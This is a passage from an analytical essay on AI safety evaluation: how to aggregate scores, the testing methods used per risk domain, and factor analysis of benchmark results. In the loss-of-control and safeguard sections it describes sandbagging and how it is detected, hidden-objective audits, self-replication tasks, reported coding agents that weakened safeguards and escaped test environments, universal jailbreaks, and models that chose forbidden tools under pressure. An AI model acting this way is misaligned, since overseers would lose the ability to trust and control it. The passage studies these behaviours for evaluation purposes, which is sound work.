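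Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of nearly 199,000 cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. They attribute this to the accuracy measures all capturing the same underlying quality. If so, voting works best where a single score was already least controversial. These were tests of knowledge and speed, so the percentages may not carry over to safety tests, but results on biology, cyber and deception seem more likely to rank models differently than three ways of counting correct answers.

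Majority voting also ignores how large the differences are. Among the four invented models, it gives the order C, A, D, B. D beats B because it does better in biology and cyber, even though it fails 95% of the deception tests. The OECD calls this method non-compensatory, since a large advantage on one indicator counts no more than a small one. For safety, that can be a serious defect, because a model with modest advantages in two domains can rank above another despite a disastrous result in a third.

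### Expected harm

Expected harm uses exchange rates that have a meaning, because it weights the probability of a harmful event in each domain, p, by its severity, s:

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃

Suppose, unrealistically, that each failure rate is also the chance of one harmful event in that domain within a year. Suppose also that an event does 1 unit of harm in biology, 10 in cyber and 1,000 in deception, perhaps because the biology tests cover only small laboratory accidents and the deception tests cover sabotage. C's expected harm is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.10 × 1,000, or about 106 units. B's is 354 and A's is 801, so the order from least to most expected harm is C, B, A.

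If we swap the severities of biology and deception, the models rank C, A, B. The domains are now in the same order of severity as under the weights of 3, 2 and 1, which put A first. So people who agree that biology is worst and deception mildest can still disagree about which model is safest, unless they also agree on how much the severities differ.

A sum like this is justified if the harms have a common unit, such as deaths or money, there is good evidence for the probabilities, and no harm is counted twice. For example, if a model deceives its supervisors to break into a computer system, testers might record the incident under both deception and cyber.

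Ordinary weighted scores have the same problem with double counting. The OECD's handbook warns that if two indicators measure one thing, that thing gets the weight of both. In the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, two of the six tests concern dishonesty, which may therefore make up a third of the total. A high correlation doesn't prove double counting, however. In one of the handbook's examples, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the handbook leaves open whether they capture the same aspect of innovation.

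A weighted average also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. The OECD cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together damaged plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. A model that is both deceptive and good at hacking might similarly be more dangerous than its separate results suggest. A weighted average of those results can't account for this combination, but an expected-harm calculation can, if someone thinks of the combined event and can estimate its probability.

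These conditions are easier to meet within a single domain. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. It combines answer quality with clinical severity levels and rough estimates of how many teenagers use each service. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Per conversation, however, the estimated burden was about one and a half times as high for Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot and a public health agency deciding which company to approach first would reasonably look at different figures. Yu and colleagues present their estimates as a guide to priorities, not as counts of teenagers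 harmed.

### Error costs and base rates

Reynolds (2026) argues in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that a score can depend on probabilities and on how bad different errors are, even if its maker never mentions them. Many safety tests mix harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones, which it should answer. Combining the two kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, into one number assumes how bad each is relative to the other. It also assumes that the mix of requests in the test matches the mix in real life.

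Suppose a cautious model refuses 20% of harmless requests and answers 2% of harmful ones, while a permissive model refuses 2% of harmless requests and answers 20% of harmful ones. On a test where 90% of the requests are harmless, the cautious model errs on 18.2% of requests and the permissive one on 3.8%. If 90% of the requests are harmful, the two error rates swap.

In actual use, harmful requests might be 1 in 100. Out of 10,000 requests, the cautious model would refuse 1,782 more harmless ones than the permissive model and answer 18 fewer harmful ones. The cautious model is better only if answering a harmful request is more than 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Helping with a bioweapon is probably that bad, but telling a rude joke probably isn't.

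Reynolds accepts choosing costs and base rates for a particular use, but he objects to treating the result as a universal score that was already in the data. He thinks each new use needs its own evidence. His pilot study had only 18 test items, but one illustrates the problem. A model refused to reveal a dummy secret, then repeated it while explaining its refusal. The response counted as a refusal but failed to protect confidential information, and a single pass-or-fail label would have to ignore one of those results.

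### Rare and severe harms

When one harm is much more severe than the others, it dominates the sum. In the example, deception accounts for 800 of A's 801 units and 100 of C's 106. If C's true chance of a harmful deception were 35% instead of 10%, C would fall behind B.

Testers could easily detect a difference of that size, but catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests for a harm with a severity of 1 million units. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so the expected harm could be between 0 and about 3,000 units. That range is wider than any of the differences between A, B and C, and it is valid only if the tests resemble real use.

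Severity can be just as uncertain. In the copyright example from Yu and colleagues, a court award at the high end of their estimates, $2.9 million, would raise the yearly cost from about $10,000 to nearly $1 million.

Some researchers therefore keep severe harms out of averages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity to get a safety score, but leaves that score out of its overall measure of reliability. Otherwise, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% might still look reliable. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms such as bias, likewise emphasizes a model's worst answers, on the view that these cause most of the harm. Both approaches make a known bad result harder to hide, but they can't reveal a failure that never occurred in testing.

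Better statistics can narrow the range somewhat. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful outputs, which could help with deployment decisions. Calculating expected harm also requires estimating how often a harmful output leads to actual damage, and how much.

A supporter of expected harm can fairly reply that this uncertainty exists under any rule, and that a precise-looking average only conceals it. They could publish the whole range instead of a single figure. But if two models have both passed every test for the worst harm, their ranges will be nearly identical, and the sum will give little reason to call either safer.

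## Domain-specific evaluation methods

An average or sum of safety results combines very different kinds of experiment. Biologists have watched beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Researchers testing hacking ability often run the model alone on a practice network, while manipulation researchers mainly study the people who talk to the model.

A domain-specific method is a way of testing designed for one risk domain, with its own question, unit and comparison group. Five domains show how much these can differ:

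| Risk domain | Question | Unit of result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | How much further does someone get with the model's help? | Share of answers or tasks that people get right | People with only the internet, or experts |
| Cyberattack | How hard an attack can the model carry out? | Tasks or steps completed | Professionals, by experience or time needed |
| Loss of control | Could the model escape supervision, and would it try? | Tasks completed, or how often and how badly it misbehaves | Earlier models, or models with a planted fault |
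| Automation of AI research | How much human research work can the model do or speed up? | Hours of human work | Researchers without the model, or with an older one |
| Manipulation | How far does the model change what people think or do? | Change in opinion or behaviour | People who did not talk to it |

### Biological and chemical misuse

The cheapest way to test for this risk is to ask the model questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets of open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score, and models' performance in chemistry was catching up.

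A model that answers questions well may still be bad at planning an experiment. The institute therefore also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions that laboratory workers follow. AI models score each protocol from 1 to 10 on whether it could work, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. To check the scores, the institute tried some of the protocols in a laboratory.

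It also asked non-experts to write protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet. Odds are easy to misread as success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 1 to 4. The AI group's odds would then be 1.175 to 1, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

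Controlled trials measure how much a model helps the kind of person who might misuse it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of written and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were probably not using the models' full abilities.

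Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

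The main outcome was success in all three of the central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Too few people succeeded in either group to tell whether the models made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

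Other results from the same trial slightly favour the models. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution. Still, the range ends well below 4, so an improvement as large as the fourfold one on written tasks looks unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models at a laboratory bench.

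Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These two trials used overlapping sets of models and got very different results, so even one domain may need several methods. Question sets can overstate how much a beginner gains, since a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Trials can understate the gain because they are small and slow, and their participants may use the models badly. The UK AI Security Institute found in its laboratory studies that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task. They also warn against treating their result as the worst case, because models and users are both improving. Neither trial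 covered chemical weapons, which require different skills and materials.

### Cyberattack

Testers can give a model the whole job because it can type commands into a computer without a person's help. The UK AI Security Institute grades its tasks by how much experience a human would need, from apprentice (less than a year) to expert (more than ten years). In late 2023, the models it tested completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By 2025, the best models completed half of them, and the institute had tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. It also measures difficulty by experts' estimates of how long a task would take an expert. By this measure, the length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

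Most of these tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to combine many. The institute therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which each goal takes several actions. In one range with nine goals, models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two, even when the institute tested each goal separately.

The chain matters because a model must succeed at every step to complete the attack. With an independent 80% chance at each of nine steps, it would complete the attack only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). At 95% for each step, it would succeed 63% of the time. A modest improvement on single tasks can therefore produce a sharp improvement on a full attack. This may have happened since the institute found that models struggle with long attacks. That finding is now out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a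 company network in 2026.

The main weakness is that a score depends on how hard the testers try. A model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The institute raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points after two weeks of experiments with the scaffold. The better scaffold also reached a 25% success rate while processing only about 13% as much text. A determined attacker might make similar improvements, so a low score could partly reflect a tester's lack of time. A high score, however, could overstate the model's ability if nobody is monitoring the practice network.

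### Loss of control

Testers can assess whether a model is capable of evading human control much as they assess its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute uses RepliBench, a set of tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Models are compared with earlier models because human professionals provide no baseline for self-replication. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, though they were better at the early stages than the later ones. The tasks are simpler than real self-replication, and the institute thought models of that time were unlikely to achieve it outside a laboratory.

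It is harder to find out whether a model would try. One approach is a behavioural audit such as Anthropic's, which also compares a model with earlier ones. But if an audit finds nothing, the model may be well behaved or the audit may have missed something, and a second audit of the same kind would not show which.

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether investigators find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal it would not disclose and gave it to four teams that did not know the goal. Three of the teams found it. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data.

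The UK AI Security Institute has done something similar with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It made models sandbag and then tried to catch them in two ways, by reading their answers and written reasoning and by looking for signs in their internal activity. With small models, the internal method worked on both easy and hard tasks, while the reading method got worse as the tasks got harder. With a larger model on a complicated task, both methods became less accurate. Part of the difficulty may be that models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, which can look like deliberate ones.

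A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, which is probably the main weakness of the approach. The institute found sandbagging harder to detect when it had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when it had told the model to underperform. So a detector's success rate depends on the method used to plant the fault, and nobody knows how a model would acquire one by itself. Another problem is that the model may suspect it is being tested, as Mythos Preview sometimes seems to have done.

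When the institute wrote its report, it had no evidence of models spontaneously sandbagging or copying themselves. Since then, OpenAI has disclosed that two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In November 2026, a month after that disclosure, California sued the company over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments. None of these incidents amounts to a lasting loss of control, but evaluators can ask whether their tests would have predicted them.

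### Automation of AI research

Evaluators track the automation of AI research, which harms nobody directly, because it could speed up the development of models that are dangerous in other ways and leave less time to prepare for them.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. It runs each model six times on each task. Then it fits a curve to the model's success rate, which one can write as

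p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human expert needs and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert half an hour and a 20% chance of completing one that takes eight hours.

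A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at things a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also thinks it probably overestimates how long tasks take people, because the professionals it times lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs.

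Others have checked how far METR's time horizons depend on its choices. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. So progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR averages only the times of people who finished a task. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

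By May 2026 the best models were approaching the limit of the tasks, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results from a larger set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The larger set included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This points to the main weakness of the original tasks, which leave out most research work that a computer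 can't mark.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents affect real research at OpenAI. EconoTimes reported that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI estimated the agents' success from August to mid-October at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The human times are estimates, since nobody did the same work by hand.

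OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. For example, agents might complete 60% of straightforward tasks and 10% of tricky ones. If the share of straightforward tasks rose from 26% in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A change in tasks could also hide improvement, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. How success is defined matters too. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that in an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and that the company's success charts left out uncertain outcomes.

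A controlled trial avoids the problem of changing tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant eight hours to speed up the same program for adapting a model, and randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with one task, which may not be typical of research. It also compared two models, so it can't show how much either speeds up work compared with no AI.

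The most relevant evidence is often inside the companies. Anthropic let METR see confidential information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress had accelerated by about a factor of two. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check most of the reasons for the estimate. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

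### Manipulation

Testing whether a model can change people's minds requires human participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in agreement with a political position between people who had talked with a model and a control group. Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. These are relative changes, so a 51% increase would raise a shift of 8 points out of 100 to about 12. Making models larger or letting them tailor arguments to the individual seemed to matter less.

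This method's weakness is that it measures persuasion, which is manipulation only if people are not properly aware of it. Someone persuaded by good evidence moves the average just as much as someone who was misled. Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this by fact-checking the models' claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Accuracy is still an imperfect test for manipulation, because an argument can be inaccurate by mistake or manipulative even when it is true.

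Some experiments are also not allowed, such as trying to talk participants into giving away their savings. And a single conversation can't show what months of contact with a chatbot would do. This gap matters because more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute lists randomised trials of emotional dependence among its methods. Those trials need to measure a different outcome from a study of political opinions and run for much longer.

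### Why the methods differ

People have a different role in each of these experiments. The beginner in a biology trial represents an attacker, while the expert in a cyber test provides a baseline for judging the model's performance. Participants in the research trials work alongside the model, and those in a persuasion experiment represent its victims. An automated audit may need no human participants, because another model can simulate the user.

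These roles follow from how the harm would come about. To cause harm with a biological weapon, someone has to do physical work, and a chatbot can only advise them. A cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers, so a test can include nearly all of it. If biologists had copied the cyber method and tested only what models could do alone, they would have seen models outperform experts on written problems but missed how few beginners completed the laboratory work. Cyber testers who relied on trials with beginners might miss a model that can carry out an attack without a skilled person.

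How evaluators can check their tests also depends on the domain. Companies notice at least some computer break-ins, and investigators can often work out how they happened. AI developers can count their own experiments, but it is hard to say why the number rose at OpenAI because, as The Rundown AI observed, its researchers had more computing power as well as better agents. There is no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks to learn from, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes, even though these leave out parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues, for example, supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

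The tests can mislead in different ways, so a correction that helps in one domain could be useless in another. The study by Hong and colleagues mainly needed more participants or easier tasks. Adding sessions would not fix an audit if the model recognised every session as a test. OpenAI could understand its agents better by giving them the same tasks every few months, but repeating the same questions in a persuasion study would still not distinguish good arguments from tricks.

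All this fits Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller's requirement that procedures match the concept they are supposed to measure. But it supports only a modest pluralism, in which evaluators choose the question, the unit and the comparison group separately for each domain, and sometimes for parts of a domain. It doesn't show that each domain needs its own science.

### Shared methods and shared errors

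A critic could say that these differences are superficial and that most of the hard problems are the same in every domain. Every evaluator has to elicit the model's full capability, decide how many trials are enough, grade the answers and find out whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. If five groups of specialists each solve these problems separately, they will duplicate work and may all make the same mistake without realising it.

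Some evaluation tools and methods are used in more than one domain. Zhang and colleagues used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's general testing platform, to test models on some of their biology questions, and the institute has published a version of Inspect for cyber tasks. The institute also used METR's time-horizon method to measure progress in hacking. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar exponential growth, although the horizons were quite different.

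Sharing methods across domains would probably help most with getting the best performance out of a model. The scaffold improvements that raised the cyber results came partly from better tools and instructions, and developers have seen the same in ordinary programming. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on one software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic one, according to the UK AI Security Institute. But if evaluators in every domain used the same poor scaffold, all their results would be too low, and the shared fault would make them seem to confirm each other. A model that was sandbagging could have the same effect.

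Statistical lessons also apply in other domains. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, and both predictions were far too high. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science as well. Researchers planning a trial of manipulation should allow for this when deciding how many people to recruit. Testers who time humans on any task, such as hacking or AI research, also have to decide how to treat people who fail it.

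So the objection is right about tools and techniques, and there is a strong case for evaluators to develop them together. The objection is a much weaker argument for a single measure. Medical researchers randomise trials of painkillers and heart drugs in the same way, but they ask patients about pain in one and count heart attacks in the other.

Tests of safeguards show that a shared method is useful but limited. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes domain-agnostic tests, which look for weaknesses anywhere in a system, from domain-specific ones, which check protection against one kind of misuse. General tests are worth doing because the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. But the effort varied greatly. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one system's protections against biological misuse,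 and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. The institute also found that the same model could be much better protected against biological misuse than against other kinds, so an evaluator who tested only the biological protections would have overestimated the rest.

Shared tools also need checking in each new setting. The institute's detectors for sandbagging worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complicated task, so a detector that works on exam questions may fail on a week of autonomous programming. AI judges mark both laboratory protocols and behavioural audits. If every domain used the same judge, any preference it had for confident writing would distort the results in all of them, so it would be safer for at least some evaluators to use a different judge.

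The case for separate methods is weakest where the domains overlap. METR's tasks for measuring progress towards automated research already include cybersecurity, and copying a model to another computer mostly requires software and system administration skills. Evaluators of hacking, research and self-replication could probably share many tasks as well as tools, provided they kept track of which question each result answers. They would have much less use for the laboratory from a biology trial or the opinion scale from a persuasion study.

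## Unity as something to be shown by evidence

Different as they are, the five domain-specific methods could still turn out to measure one quantity, and an average of their results would then be a reasonable estimate of it. Cartwright wants people to show how far a law reaches before they rely on it, and the claim that a single "safety" lies behind many test results needs the same kind of support. The four tests below are not hers, but they apply her demand to safety scores:

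- Results correlate across models, so a model that does well in one domain tends to do well in others.
- The pattern holds in new model families, not only in the models that first showed it.
- The total predicts something outside itself, such as results on an unseen test or the number of serious incidents.
- Changing a model's behaviour in one domain changes it in others.

Correlation is the easiest of these to find and proves the least. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child to read does not make their feet grow. A safety score that passed only the correlation test might still be a useful summary of the particular models compared.

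### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the usual tool for the first test. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per safety test, and it has five steps:

1. Turn every column the same way round, so that higher always means safer.
2. Rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. It is 1 if two tests rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.
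4. Look for a hidden score for each model, called a factor, that would produce these correlations.
5. If one factor does not reproduce them well, try two, then three.

With one factor, a model's result on a test is

x = λf + e

Here f is the model's hidden score, λ is the test's loading (how strongly the test reflects the factor), and e is whatever is peculiar to that test. If the e's are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The first two should then correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.30. If the last two correlated at 0.70 instead, and every other pair correlated as predicted, those two would have to share something that the first two lack, and no single factor could fit all the correlations.

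Even a table of random numbers has a largest factor, so analysts need a way to decide how many factors are real. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that explain more variation than the random ones do. They can also measure how well the factors reproduce the actual correlations. Some of the studies below use principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variation between models.

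None of this shows what a factor is. It could be a trait inside the models or the size of each company's safety budget.

### A wide spread within one model

Much of the evidence against a single quantity comes from models that do well on some topics and badly on others. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five openly available models for help with seven kinds of wrongdoing, using 20 scenarios for each kind and making each request three times. Google's Gemma 3 gave substantial help with 8% of the requests about human trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance systems, so its average of 44% is far from both. Across all five models, compliance ranged from 14.7% for trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance. Gemma 3 was also the main judge of the answers, including its own. A second model agreed with its verdicts on about 95% of a sample of 140 answers from other models, but no human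 checked the verdicts.

These figures are a good reason to publish results by topic. They don't refute a common factor, because some topics may be harder for every model. A whole class can do worse at calculus than at arithmetic while the same pupils come top in both. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of a question, puts this into a formula:

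P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a safe answer, θ is the model's general safety, b is the difficulty of the request, and a is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. If a is 1, θ is 0, and b is −2.4 for trafficking and 2.6 for surveillance, the model will help with 8% of trafficking requests and 93% of surveillance requests, as Gemma 3 did. A safer model with a θ of 1 would help with 3% and 83%. Both models' rates differ widely between the two topics, but one number per model and one per topic account for all of that variation.

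Stronger evidence against a common factor would be models changing places more than chance would explain, with A safer than B in one domain and less safe in another. Bugaud's five models mostly kept their order. The rank correlation was positive for all 21 pairs of topics and averaged 0.68. Bugaud puts the probability of getting 21 positive results by chance at less than one in two million, but this calculation treats the pairs as independent, when they all come from seven rankings of the same five models. Some models did change places. About 24% of the variation came from particular models responding differently to particular scenarios, compared with 15% from overall differences between models, although some of that 24% must be chance.

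Topic difficulty also affects how to read *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025). Contreras, whose company sells the testing tool, scored 20 commercial models in ten domains. Average safety scores by domain ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The models' overall averages ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R, yet Haiku scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, while Command R scored 90.9% on misinformation. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models.

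That last result is weaker than it looks. The analysis treated a model's ten domain scores as ten readings of the same thing, so the large differences in difficulty between domains counted as noise. Removing those differences, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the F ratio from 1.68 to about 6.5. The ratio is about 1 when models do not differ, so this is strong evidence that some of the models are safer than others on average. The same figures imply a typical correlation between domains of roughly 0.35, so a model's result in one domain would account for only about an eighth of the variation in another.

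*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether models would misuse simulated tools in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. In each scenario, a safe tool and a forbidden one could do the same job, but the safe one always returned an error. Messages put the model under growing pressure, such as deadlines or financial losses. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Each model's rate varied between the four domains, and Sehwag and colleagues conclude from this that weaknesses are domain-specific. Differences in difficulty between the domains could also explain some of that variation.

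Their experiment with tool names is a bigger problem for a single score. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when its name sounded harmful, and in 59.3% when the same tool had a harmless name, although the instructions warned against it both times. The effect was much larger for some models than for others, so a ranking may depend partly on wording unrelated to how dangerous the action is.

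Model rankings change far more from test to test in *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compares 14 models on nine tests related to severe risks. No model led outright on more than two tests, though GPT-4o led or tied for the lead on four. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had the best average but shared last place on manipulation, with a safety rate of 1.11%. GLM-4.5-Air had the worst average but a perfect score on one test. The average correlation across all 36 pairs of tests works out at about 0.06, so a good result on one test is generally a poor guide to the result on another.

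Some of this disorder probably comes from the tests. Two had average scores of about 95% or higher, which leaves little room for real differences, and another has scores only in multiples of 1/32, which suggests very few trials. One test covers dangerous knowledge, while several others concern honesty. But not all of the disorder looks like noise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 11.6% on the manipulation test, while the others averaged around 30%. Two of those reasoning models tied for first place on a test of deception. If reasoning makes models better in one respect and worse in another, their average score could stay the same while both risks changed.

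### Results that rise and fall together

HELM AIR, a safety benchmark in Stanford's HELM collection, gives nearly the opposite picture. The Future of Life Institute copied its results for eight models in November 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer:

| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
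| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

To correlate two columns, we subtract each column's average from its entries, multiply the two results for each model and add up the eight products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares. For system and societal risks this is 0.360/√(0.467 × 0.351), or 0.89. The six correlations are:

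| | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Content safety | | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Societal | | | 0.99 |

A single component captures about 95% of the variation in this table. Anyone who saw only these results would reasonably conclude that one score was enough.

There are several reasons to expect lower correlations elsewhere. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.89 runs from about 0.50 to 0.98. All four categories belong to one benchmark with one way of scoring, so if the scoring favoured a certain style of refusal, a model that refused in that style would score higher in every category. The models also come from eight companies and range from very cautious to very permissive, and a wide range tends to raise correlations. Even on this benchmark, the order at the top depends on the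 category. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17 points out of 100 on system risks and lost to it by 5 on content safety.

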